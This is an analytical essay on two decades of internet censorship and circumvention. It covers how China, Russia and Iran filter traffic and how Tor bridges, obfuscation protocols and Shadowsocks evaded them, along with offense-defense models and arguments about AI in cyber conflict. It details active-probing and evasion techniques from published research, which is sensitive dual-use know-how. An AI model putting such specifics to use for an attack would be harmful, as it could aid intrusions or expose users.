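# What two decades of internet censorship and circumvention suggest about AI and the balance between attack and defense

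## Who is the attacker and who is the defender when a state censors the internet?

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or degrading of access to websites and online services, usually by a government acting through the companies that carry its country's internet traffic. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) cites a study that found 62 of 70 countries had used at least one technical method of censorship against their own citizens over a twenty-year period. Circumvention means getting past such blocks with software that reroutes or disguises a user's traffic. It is nearly as old as the blocking. *How to Achieve Blocking Resistance for Existing Systems* (2004) already describes projects such as TriangleBoy and Peekabooty, which aimed to relay blocked pages through networks of other people's computers.

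The offense-defense balance is, informally, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of defending against them. Scholars of international security first applied the term to the capture of territory, and writers on cybersecurity now use it for computer break-ins as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, add a condition that matters a good deal for censorship, which is that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also argue that progress in AI will in effect multiply the software vulnerabilities that actors can discover, so it would help to know how the balance changes when both sides grow more capable. Censors and circumventors have been growing more capable for two decades, and outside researchers have measured much of what they did. To draw lessons from that record, we first need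 to establish which side is the attacker, because specialists assign the roles in the opposite way from what a company's network administrator would expect.

### From a web address to a web page

When someone types the address of a news site into a browser, the browser first sends the site's name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which returns an IP address, the number routers use to deliver traffic to the right machine. Most of these queries travel unencrypted, so a censor can read them. It can then drop the query, which stops the page from loading, or reply with a false address. On some Chinese networks, filtering equipment examines every DNS query in transit and injects a forged answer when the name is on the blocklist. In a demonstration described in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), a query is sent to an unused address in China, where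 there is no machine to answer. It gets no reply if the name is harmless and a forged reply if the name is censored. Browsers can now encrypt their DNS queries, and censors in China, Iran and Kazakhstan have responded by targeting the servers that offer encrypted DNS.

Once the browser has the IP address, it starts sending packets, the small units into which the internet divides all traffic. Each packet carries the destination's IP address unencrypted in its header, because routers need to read it to deliver the packet. The censor can therefore keep a list of forbidden addresses and discard every packet bound for them. This takes few resources and works whatever protocol the user chooses, but it also blocks every other site that shares a forbidden address. *Ignoring the Great Firewall of China* (Clayton, Murdoch and Watson, 2006) quotes a 2003 measurement in which 69.8% of websites under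 .com, .org and .net shared an IP address with at least 50 others. Large routers also have room for only a few thousand blocked addresses.

Next, the browser and server set up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The browser's opening message is sent before encryption begins, and it normally contains the site's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). One machine often hosts many sites, so the server needs the name to present the right certificate, but a censor can read it too. Hall and colleagues report that China, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, South Korea, Turkey, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates filter widely on SNI. Circumventors exploited this field through domain fronting, in which the SNI names an allowed site while the encrypted request names a blocked one on the same cloud service.

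The more direct remedy is to encrypt the field. In 2020 China began blocking every connection that used an early version, Encrypted SNI. Its successor, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026. With the name hidden, a censor can still see the IP address and the sizes, timing and directions of the packets.

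### Two national systems

The Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, is the largest in the world and sits mainly at the choke points where traffic crosses the country's border. Leaked files analysed in GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* show that government agencies share the engineering with contractors, including Geedge Networks and the MESA Lab of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge has also set up provincial systems separate from the national one, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

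Clayton and colleagues made one of the earliest careful measurements of China's firewall. They could test it from Cambridge, by requesting pages from a web server inside China, because it filtered traffic in both directions. Ordinary requests went through, but a request containing the text "?falun" set off a burst of forged reset packets, which computers use to close a connection. A counter in each packet, which drops by one at every router, had a different value in the resets than in the server's genuine packets, so the resets must have come from equipment between the two machines. For around 20 minutes on average, further connections between the same machines also failed, whatever they contained, if they used similar port numbers.

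But the firewall had let the genuine packets through unchanged. When the researchers configured both ends of the connection to ignore resets, the complete page arrived, with 28 resets among the data.

This weakness came from the firewall's design, which used devices based on the intrusion detection systems that companies install to spot break-ins. Clayton and colleagues inferred that these devices inspected a copy of the traffic alongside the router and could not remove a packet from the router's queue. The devices also examined each packet separately, so splitting the forbidden word across two packets defeated them. At first only about two-thirds of the test packets triggered a block, which the researchers attributed to a lack of resources, but after a few days nearly all of them did. The researchers expected a long series of moves and countermoves, and thought the advantage "would swing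 decisively to the firewall" if its operators paid for equipment that kept track of whole connections.

Russia's system does keep track of them. It consists of filtering boxes called TSPU, a Russian acronym for "technical means of countering threats". The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies and controls the boxes, and a law of May 2019 requires telecom operators to install them. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, identified over a million internet addresses in 650 networks behind such boxes, about 70% of them within two network hops of a box. Because the boxes stand in the path of the traffic, they can discard packets outright, and ignoring resets doesn't help a user if the page never arrives.

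### How people get around a block, and what the censor does about it

The usual way past these checks is a proxy, a server outside the censored network that fetches blocked pages for the user. The censor's equipment then detects a connection to the proxy but not to the blocked site. A virtual private network (VPN) does much the same through an encrypted tunnel that can carry all of a device's traffic. Companies originally used VPNs to connect their office networks, and many still depend on them, which makes a general ban awkward. Users of a commercial VPN have to trust its provider instead of their local internet company.

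Tor is a free network of volunteer-run relays that sends traffic through several relays in turn, under several layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and has access only to the addresses immediately before and after it, so no single relay can link a user to a destination. Tor was designed for anonymity, but people soon adopted it to reach blocked sites. By 2006, according to an informal study, perhaps ten thousand people in China used it each day. Censors could stop them with little effort, because Tor publishes a directory of its relays so that users' software can find them, and a censor can download the same directory and block every address in it.

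Dingledine and Mathewson (2006), in *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system*, proposed bridges, which Tor still uses. Bridges are relays whose addresses never appear in the public directory. In 2006 Tor had just over 800 relays but hundreds of thousands of users, and if some of those users relayed traffic for others, a censor would have to block a much larger and constantly changing set of addresses. The difficulty then shifts to what the paper calls discovery. A user in China has to learn a bridge's address, and the censor can learn it too by posing as a user.

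Hiding an address also doesn't change what the traffic looks like. Deep packet inspection (DPI), which examines the contents and pattern of packets as well as their addresses, can expose a circumvention tool even when the contents of its packets are unreadable. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) describes two cases in which a censor identified Tor without decrypting anything. China recognized the list of encryption methods that Tor's software offered in its opening message, which differed from the lists other programs sent. Iran recognized Tor's servers by their certificates, which would soon expire, while those of most commercial sites were valid for many years.

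A censor must recognise the traffic it wants to stop, and then stop it. Stopping it is the simpler task, since the censor can drop packets, forge resets, redirect the browser to a warning page, or slow the connection until the user gives up. Most of the contest is over recognition, which encryption has changed. The censor could see what a user was reading on an unencrypted page, but with an encrypted tunnel it has to judge whether the connection belongs to a circumvention tool. It will sometimes miss a tool and let people through, or flag an ordinary connection and cause collateral damage to businesses and users it had no wish to disturb. A censor in doubt can also connect to the suspected server and test whether it behaves like a proxy, which researchers call active probing.

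### Assigning the roles

The censor is the defender, and the circumventor is the attacker. Like a company's security team, but on a national scale, the censor controls the boundary of a network, watches the traffic for signs of unwanted connections, and tries to cut these off without interrupting everyone else's work. The circumventor, like an intruder, needs only one way through. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the same asymmetry with a wall along a border. An attacker can concentrate on any gap that remains, so a wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half.

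Censors and network defenders also use similar equipment. Intrusion detection was central to the Great Firewall in 2006, and Hall and colleagues report that censors still typically run deep packet inspection on clusters of intrusion detection machines. Master and Spafford point out that the software and tactics for filtering are the same whether or not anyone would call the result censorship. They list American corporate products that were found in national systems, such as Blue Coat in Egypt, Qatar and Saudi Arabia and McAfee SmartFilter in Bahrain, Iran and Tunisia. Clayton and colleagues addressed their findings to China and also to "enterprises" that protect themselves with similar resets. Russia's 2019 law is framed as network defense against threats to the "stability, security, and integrity" of the country's communications.

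Tor's designers use the labels the other way round. Dingledine and Mathewson's paper calls the censor "the attacker" and "the adversary" throughout, and Dixon and colleagues treat "censor" and "adversary" as synonyms. This is natural for developers, because they are protecting relays and users' connections to them from a censor who is trying to find and disable them. The attacks that Dingledine and Mathewson list are the censor's ordinary methods of searching packets for patterns, blocking addresses at a firewall and forging DNS answers. They add that a censor can sign up for the emails in which proxy companies announce new addresses.

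The choice of labels affects what general claims about attack and defense mean here. One familiar claim is that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. If the circumventor is the attacker, the single success is one open route across the border. If the censor is the attacker, it is one telltale feature of a circumvention tool, such as a certificate that expires too soon, and the tool's developers must get every visible detail right. Both descriptions are accurate, since a border has many possible gaps and a tool has many possible flaws, so either could support the claim that attackers benefit from needing only one opening. The labels also affect how new technology is classified. A machine-learning system that detects VPN traffic strengthens the defense if the censor is the defender, but it strengthens the offense if the censor is the attacker, as Tor's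 designers consider it to be.

How well a censor has done also depends on which role we give it. A censor that blocks nine bridges out of ten has failed as a defender meant to seal a border, since anyone who knows the tenth bridge can still get out, but it has done fairly well as an attacker trying to disable a service. Dingledine and Mathewson assumed that censors do not aim for complete blocking, because forbidden information known only to a few people does them little harm, and that they concentrate on popular or conspicuous tools. Clayton and colleagues also thought that the firewall's operators might be satisfied with stopping a proportion of accesses. So even once the roles are fixed, analysts need to state the objective each time, as Garfinkel and Dafoe require.

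From here on, the circumventor is the attacker and the censor is the defender. These roles roughly match those in hacking, where one side holds a network and the other wants a way through it. But an intruder usually starts outside and breaks in, whereas a censored user starts inside and has helpers abroad. A closer parallel is probably malware that has to send stolen data out of a company unnoticed. The labels don't indicate who is in the right, so a student reading banned news is an attacker and the ministry that blocks the page is a defender.

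### The main rounds

The contest is still getting more expensive. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) puts Russia's traffic filtering budget for the next three years at a record 60 billion rubles. Roskomnadzor has spent 2.27 billion rubles on filtering that uses machine learning, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026). Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* covers a plan the digital development ministry is reportedly considering to send all foreign traffic through TSPU boxes.

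| Date | Round | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Volunteer relay projects such as TriangleBoy and Peekabooty | *How to Achieve Blocking Resistance for Existing Systems* |
| 2006 | Researchers measure China's keyword filter and evade it | Clayton and colleagues |
| 2006 | Tor's designers propose bridges | Dingledine and Mathewson |
| 2007 onward | China combines address blocking, recognition of Tor traffic and probing of Tor relays | Dixon and colleagues |
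| February 2012 | Iran blocks circumvention tools and much TLS traffic | Dixon and colleagues |
| 2013 | Iran allows only web and DNS ports, then gives up the rule | Master and Spafford |
| 2013 onward | Domain fronting spreads; large internet companies later disable it | Dixon and colleagues; Hall and colleagues |
| 2018 | China bans VPNs that lack state approval | Master and Spafford |
| May 2019 | Russian law requires operators to install TSPU boxes | Xue and colleagues |
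| 2020 | Iran blocks all but three protocols | Hall and colleagues |
| 2020 | China blocks Encrypted SNI | Hall and colleagues |
| March 2021 | Russia slows Twitter nationwide through TSPU | Xue and colleagues |
| March 2022 | Russia blocks Western social media and independent news | Xue and colleagues |
| 2026 | Iran cuts off outside access for months during conflict with the United States | Master and Spafford |
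| March 2026 | Encrypted Client Hello becomes a Proposed Standard | Rescorla and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Russia plans record spending on traffic filtering | Meduza |
| October 2026 | Russian ministry reportedly considers TSPU filtering for all foreign traffic | Meduza |
| November 2026 | Press reports Roskomnadzor's spending on machine-learning filters | The Moscow Times |

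## What do theories predict when both sides become more capable?

Scholars of war have often expressed the offense-defense balance as a single number. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote Sean Lynn-Jones's definition, in which a 3:1 balance means an attacking state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million. It implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this assumes too much, and they ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In the two cases they model in detail, equal growth helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

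### A balance that depends on the level of investment

Their starting point is a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study conflict. It gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is some measure of the attacker's success. For censorship, A could cover the developers, servers and volunteers behind circumvention tools, D could cover the filtering equipment and its staff, and S could be the number of people who reach blocked sites on a given day. Analysts can measure investment in money, in capabilities such as tanks or proxies, or in lost utility, meaning everything a side gives up to compete. Lost utility suits censors because their blocks also cause collateral damage.

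Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. Ratio-for-success sets a target, s, and asks how cheaply the attacker can reach it:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

A value of 10 would mean that circumventors could keep, say, a million people connected on a tenth of what the censor spends. Success-from-a-ratio works the other way round. It assumes that the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, and asks how well the attacker does:

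success-from-a-ratio = F(D ÷ r, D)

With r = 10, this would be the number of people who get through when the censor spends ten times as much as the circumventors. Higher values of either measure favour the attacker. Both vary with D, so the balance can shift even if the ratio of spending stays the same.

### Ten vulnerabilities

The model closest to hacking concerns zero days, which are software vulnerabilities that the developers and users of the software don't know about. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has N flaws and nobody adds new ones. Each side searches at random, independently of the other, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A of them or all N, whichever is smaller. The defender misses a fraction (N − min(N, D)) / N of all the flaws, and therefore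 the same fraction of the attacker's finds. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero days:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
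| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, the attacker still finds more as effort grows, but the defender already knows about most of them. The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort needed for success follows the same pattern, favoring the attacker at first and the defender later. To expect one zero day, a flaw the defender hasn't found, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender's 5, but 5 units against a defender's 8, and no amount is enough once the defender's effort exceeds 9. An attacker who puts in twice the defender's effort can expect 5 zero days when the defender puts in 5 units, but still gets none when the defender puts in 10.

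The turning point depends on N, which nobody knows for real software. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker keeps an average of 9.9 of its ten, so the defender's work makes almost no difference. Eric Rescorla, later a co-author of the Encrypted Client Hello standard, argued in 2005 that this is usually the case, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the particular flaws that a defender fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that he may be right at low levels of investment, but they disagree with him about what happens later, when defenders have better tools and can find most of the flaws in a system.

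The assumption that the two sides search independently also matters. If both found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who only matched the defender's effort would gain nothing, however large that effort was. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in what they find than human researchers do, which would help defenders. But growth in the number of discoveries may also help attackers, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

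For example, if Tor has ten unlisted bridges, users know the addresses of five, and the censor has independently found five, then on average 2.5 of the users' bridges should still be usable. But a censor that collects addresses by posing as a user tends to find the same bridges as real users, so fewer of the users' bridges survive than the formula implies.

### The conditions for OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion. The front has ten points, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. Suppose at most one unit can usefully fit at a point. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker gets 0.8 units through the line. With 2 units each, it gets 1.2 through, with 4 it gets 0.8,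 and with 5 it gets none.

Invasions and software flaws have little in common, so the two authors looked for what produces the same curve in both. They found four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, although a contest could show the pattern without meeting all four.

Under *local defense superiority*, an attack fails at any point the defender has fully covered. For example, a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero day. In censorship, this means that almost nobody gets through on a route once the censor has recognised it and acted against it. The condition doesn't always hold. In 2006, the Great Firewall's forged resets failed against computers that ignored them. A censor may also leave a recognised route open because closing it would cut off businesses it wants to protect.

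*Defensive saturation* requires that a defender who invests enough can cover every point. A censor would have to find and block each proxy, protocol and disguise as it came into use. An allowlist achieves full coverage faster by blocking everything the censor hasn't approved, but causes heavy collateral damage.

Saturation isn't possible in every contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever surround itself with enough interceptors to stop all incoming missiles, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, the number of missiles that hit the ship grows as both arsenals grow. A censor whose filter always catches 90% of circumvention attempts is in a similar position. When attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the filter grows to match, the number that reach blocked pages rises from 100 to 1,000, even though the success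 rate stays at 10%.

*Gap exploitation* means that, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead of the defender at one or more points. Circumventors have this advantage whenever users know of a bridge that the censor hasn't found, or a tool uses a protocol that the filter doesn't yet recognise.

The remaining condition, *aggregative success*, is that an attack achieves nothing if it fails at every point, but something worthwhile if it succeeds at any point. Whether the second part is true of censorship depends on the goal. One open route is enough to get a document out of a country, but it can't supply ten million people with daily news, because a single bridge couldn't carry the traffic and most of them would never hear of it.

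Both models also assume a fixed number of gaps and a single round in which each side commits all its resources at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. They add that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. New software flaws are mostly accidents, but circumventors create new routes on purpose, by renting another server or altering a protocol, often in direct response to the latest block. If creating routes takes circumventors fewer resources than finding them takes the censor, N keeps growing and the defender's phase may never begin. But a thousand servers that run the same recognisable software may amount to a single gap, because one good detector can find them all.

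Garfinkel and Dafoe think technology can alter a balance by increasing investment, by creating a new form of conflict, or by changing what a given investment achieves, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. The spread of encryption is an example of the third, since it reduced what a filtering box could read, however much the censor had paid for it. A rise in circumvention that followed from encryption would therefore be weak evidence about OD-scaling.

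### Arguments about AI and skill

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) takes a more piecemeal approach, drawing from the literature nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Several of these arguments conflict directly. Attackers need only one success, but they usually have to get past several layers of defense, and a misstep at any layer can expose them. They choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design the network, can observe almost anything on it, and can give their own AI systems as much computing power as they can afford. An attacker inside someone else's network must use little computing power or risk discovery.

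Lohn then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument, and concluded that the domain is "too multifaceted for a single answer". For example, suppose a superior defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and an inferior attacking AI finds a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed, but if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no weakness left to exploit.

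Some of the eighteen arguments change when the defender is a censor. Defenders are supposed to benefit from shaping the terrain, but a censor controls only the cables and routers within its territory. Engineers elsewhere design most of the protocols that run over them, including Encrypted Client Hello. Attackers are supposed to benefit from secrecy, but many circumvention projects have to release their software publicly, so the censor can download and study it. The argument that defenders must keep their systems reliable applies almost unchanged, because a national filter that breaks online banking creates trouble for the government.

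Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, attributes much of attackers' apparent advantage to how organisations are run. Slayton accepts the probabilistic argument that when a complex system has a vast number of randomly distributed flaws, the defender probably won't find and patch every one before an attacker finds it. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and a well-run organisation can check for common errors before it releases software, scan continually for flaws and install updates promptly. In Slayton's view, attackers seem dominant mainly because they pursue relatively simple goals against poorly managed defenders.

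The main evidence is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence about how the plant worked, much of which engineers had never written down. Both sides spent more on skilled labour than on technology. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the general balance between attack and defence from one operation, but it matters less for the point about skill, which the reviewer considered the most important part of the work. For censorship, that point suggests that two governments with the same filtering equipment could get quite different results.

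Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, because it can monitor far more data than human staff can and respond at the speed of an automated attack. But Withers thinks frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might reverse this, partly because of what they cost to run. Conventional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, whereas the best AI models perform better the longer they run, which costs more money. A defender may be unable to afford that performance across all its systems, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. Withers also doubts that defenders will run out of vulnerabilities to find, because complex software has an "effectively inexhaustible" number of them under current methods of development. In the zero-day model, this means N is so large that both sides stay on the part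 of the curve where growth helps the attacker.

A censor faces the same problem of limited resources, because it has to examine every connection that crosses its border, while a circumventor has to disguise only its own. An AI detector that needed a second of computation per connection would be impractical for checking all traffic, but the censor could use a test that needs less computation to pick out suspicious connections and run the detector only on those.

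The second reason is full automation. Sophisticated attacks have required months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which makes them hard to time with a military operation. An AI system that handled every stage would remove this delay. It might also work inside a network without the outside instructions that often give an intruder away. Withers described such a system as speculative in September 2025. Later that year Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the tasks in a campaign against about 30 targets. The group failed to breach most of them.

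Finally, attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders. A failed intrusion may do the attacker little harm, but a defensive system that shuts down the wrong server disrupts the organisation it is supposed to protect. This argument applies less well to censorship than to hacking. A wrongful block does harm the censor's own economy, but a circumvention tool that fails to disguise its traffic can expose a user to the police.

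The details of the Claude campaign come from Maschmeyer (2026), *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, who draws the opposite conclusion about who benefits. Maschmeyer argues that attack depends on deception and defense on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. Automation makes attackers faster, but it doesn't make the most capable ones more effective. If this is right, AI should help censors more than circumventors, because censors largely try to recognise traffic that circumventors try to disguise. Maschmeyer regards the weakness at deception as intrinsic to language models, which is a risky assumption while those models are improving so quickly at hacking. The argument also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, and Maschmeyer concedes that attackers could still win if patching is slow.

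### Five claims to test

These works suggest five claims that the history of internet censorship can test. Some of the authors hold them only with reservations.

1. The side that needs only one success has the advantage. Withers states this as a historical fact about cyberspace. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a related case, that attack is easier because defenders must secure against every type of attack, but Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, finds government operations more balanced. For censorship, the claim predicts that circumventors will keep getting through. A border with no working route for months would count against it. So would a censor that kept most of its population away from blocked sites for years although experts could always find a way out, because the single success would then have brought most people no benefit.

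2. Equal growth helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe propose this as a useful baseline assumption. Lohn sketches a different sequence, in which moderately capable AI favours defenders, expert AI favours attackers, and superhuman AI may favour defenders again. The claim is difficult to refute from totals alone. If circumvention rose for twenty years, both sides might still be far from saturation, and if it fell, the censor might simply have outspent its opponents. It is more informative to look at coverage. If censors and circumventors both invested much more, and the share of new routes that censors managed to find and close stayed flat, then censors were not approaching saturation and the contest would look more like missile defense.

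3. Advantages are short-lived. Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog include this among 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, which Lohn reviews. One simple change by a defender can make an attacker's tool useless. Lohn expects AI to speed up this turnover, but adds that attackers who can quickly build new tools will suffer less from losing old ones. The evidence against the claim would be a circumvention tool, or a method of blocking, that went on working for years after the other side had understood it and tried to defeat it. Years in which nobody tried shouldn't count, since a tool with few users can survive because the censor hasn't bothered with it.

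4. Automation most helps the side that was short of skilled labour. Lohn argues this for defenders, who have too few security professionals, and expects small organisations to gain more than large companies that already employ experts. Maschmeyer argues it for attackers, among whom the least skilled gain most. A shortage of labour may also prevent a side from adopting new tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about "trailing-edge organizations" (2025), which run old software, staff security poorly and struggle to follow best practices. If small circumvention projects were shorter of engineers than the states they opposed, the claim would fail if automation shortened the censors' response times more than the projects' own. The shortage has to be established separately, however. A ministry with plenty of money may still lack people who can analyse a new protocol, and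 the same result would then support the claim.

5. New technology rarely moves the balance for long. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, defends this view on historical grounds. Garfinkel and Dafoe give reasons to doubt it, since they think technology can alter a balance both by changing what an investment achieves and by raising the level of investment. A single technology that markedly changed the share of people who got through, and whose effect lasted for years despite the other side's efforts to reverse it, would count against the claim. The rapid failure of individual tools would not, because each side may replace what it loses and leave the balance roughly where it was.

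## How did censors learn to find hidden proxies, and how did the proxies answer?

After censors blocked Tor's public relays by address, Tor's operators put the 2006 proposal for unlisted bridges into practice. They gave out bridge addresses a few at a time, by email and through a website. A censor who wanted them all would need many email accounts and IP addresses, or people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. China requested addresses and also searched its own network traffic for bridges.

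### From unlisted bridges to active probing

A secret address didn't hide Tor's distinctive use of TLS. After trying to make it less conspicuous, Tor's developers turned to pluggable transports, separate programs that disguise Tor's traffic. The first, obfs2, appeared in 2012 as a quick response to filtering in Iran. It encrypted the whole stream again so that it looked like random bytes, but each connection began by sending the key. A censor could try decrypting the next few bytes with the first few and learn at once whether the connection carried Tor. Its successor, obfs3, used a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the two ends work out a shared key without sending it, so a censor who only listens can't decrypt the traffic.

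Such a censor can tell that a stream looks random, but blocking every random-looking stream risks blocking legitimate traffic too. Active probing lets the censor check whether the server is a proxy. In late 2011 Leif Nixon noticed that random data from Chinese addresses was reaching a server soon after genuine logins from other addresses in China. Tim Wilde then found probes aimed at Tor while investigating reports that China blocked bridges within minutes of their first use. *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) is the most detailed study of this probing. For an ordinary bridge with no pluggable transport, the process ran as follows.

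1. A user in China connected to the bridge, and Tor's software sent its TLS opening message with its unusual list of encryption methods.
2. A sensor on the network recognised the message.
3. A machine at a different Chinese address connected to the same server, set up TLS and sent the first message of the Tor protocol, which lists the versions a program supports.
4. If the server replied as a Tor bridge would, the prober hung up. The firewall then discarded the server's replies to users who tried to connect, so no new connection could form.

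To measure how well this worked, Ensafi and colleagues set up six unadvertised bridges in Amazon's cloud and six clients in China, each of which repeatedly contacted its own bridge. Three clients were on the commercial network China Unicom and three on CERNET, the national education network. Over about three months, the clients' attempts succeeded at these rates.

| Protocol | CERNET | China Unicom |
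|---|---|---|
| Tor without a transport | 12% | 2% |
| obfs2 | 98% | 89% |
| obfs3 | 98% | 86% |

China's firewall blocked the plain Tor bridges almost completely, although only the researchers knew their addresses. During the experiment it seldom blocked the obfs2 and obfs3 bridges, which is harder to explain because it evidently could identify them. A server run by one of the researchers had been receiving probes for obfs2 since January 2013, and later received them for obfs3 as well.

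Another experiment made one bridge in France look like about 600 by accepting connections on that many ports, the numbers that distinguish services on one machine. It attracted 622 probes, and the probers came back about 12 hours later, presumably to check whether the bridges were still running. More than half of the 622 probes arrived within a second of the connection that prompted them, whereas in 2011 the system had apparently worked through a queue every 15 minutes.

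Bridge operators couldn't simply refuse connections from the probers. The researcher's server logged 16,464 probes from 14,163 addresses, and 95% of those addresses appeared only once. When the researchers scanned some of the addresses a few hours later, they found what looked like ordinary home computers. Yet counters in the probes' packets followed a few shared sequences, which implied that a few central processes controlled them all. Ensafi and colleagues thought, but couldn't prove, that the probes went out through a large network of proxies. If so, the censor was using proxies as circumventors do, with too many addresses for bridge operators to list.

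The system also had weaknesses. Its Tor probes used versions of the protocol that Tor had replaced in October 2011. When the researchers altered a bridge to ignore those versions, the probes still arrived, but the firewall didn't block the bridge. Splitting the opening message into 20-byte pieces prevented probing. Neither trick was a lasting defense, because ignoring old versions would also shut out real users with old software, and the censor could repair its sensor.

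### Proxies that ask for a secret

A more durable defense was to make the server respond only to clients that could prove they had a secret. In ScrambleSuit and its successor obfs4, the user receives the secret along with the bridge's address, and the client must prove it has the secret in its first message. A prober that has only the address and port can't confirm that it has found a bridge.

Shadowsocks, one of China's most popular circumvention tools, relies on a similar idea. Its client and server share a password and encrypt everything they exchange, so the traffic looks random from the first byte. Many people rent a server and install the software themselves, or buy access from a reseller. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 21% used it. *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (2020) found that the Great Firewall could test these servers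 without the password.

The firewall first identified suspicious connections using only the first packet of data. To find out which packets it treated as suspicious, the researchers sent random data to servers that didn't run Shadowsocks. They varied the packets' length and their entropy, a measure of randomness that reaches 8 bits per byte when every value is equally likely. Packets with an entropy of 7.2 were almost four times as likely to provoke a probe as packets with an entropy of 3.0, and nearly all the packets that provoked one were between 160 and 700 bytes long. Even then, the firewall tested only a small sample, sending fewer than 4,000 probes of the main kind in response to about 942,000 connections in one experiment.

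The main kind of probe was a replay. The censor couldn't produce a valid first message because it didn't know the password, but it could record one from a real user and send it again. A server with no defense against replays accepted the copy and sent back data. Other probes were replays with a few bytes changed, or random data of carefully chosen lengths. Some older Shadowsocks servers, for example, kept waiting if they received 8 random bytes but usually broke off the connection if they received 9, and the firewall sent probes of 7, 8 and 9 bytes. The firewall also probed in stages. One of the researchers' servers didn't reply to probes for 310 hours, and soon after they set it to reply, new types of probe began to arrive.

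A server can guard against replays by recording every first message it has accepted and rejecting repeats. But replays came anywhere from 0.28 seconds to 570 hours (more than three weeks) later, so a server would have to keep its records indefinitely, even through restarts, while the censor needed to store only a few messages. Alice and colleagues recommended also putting the time in each message, so that the server can reject old messages and store records of only recent ones.

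A proxy that refuses probes can still be recognised by how it closes the connection after receiving data it can't use. *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* (2020), by Sergey Frolov, Jack Wampler and Eric Wustrow, identified several proxies this way, according to a summary by Alice and colleagues. Each program waited for a particular time before closing the connection. On Linux, the type of closing packet also depends on whether the program has read all the data it received. Version 1.0.6 of OutlineVPN, which uses the Shadowsocks protocol, waited for more data if it received fewer than 50 bytes, closed the connection normally at exactly 50, and reset it above 50. A censor could therefore recognise it from three short probes, even though it revealed nothing about its contents.

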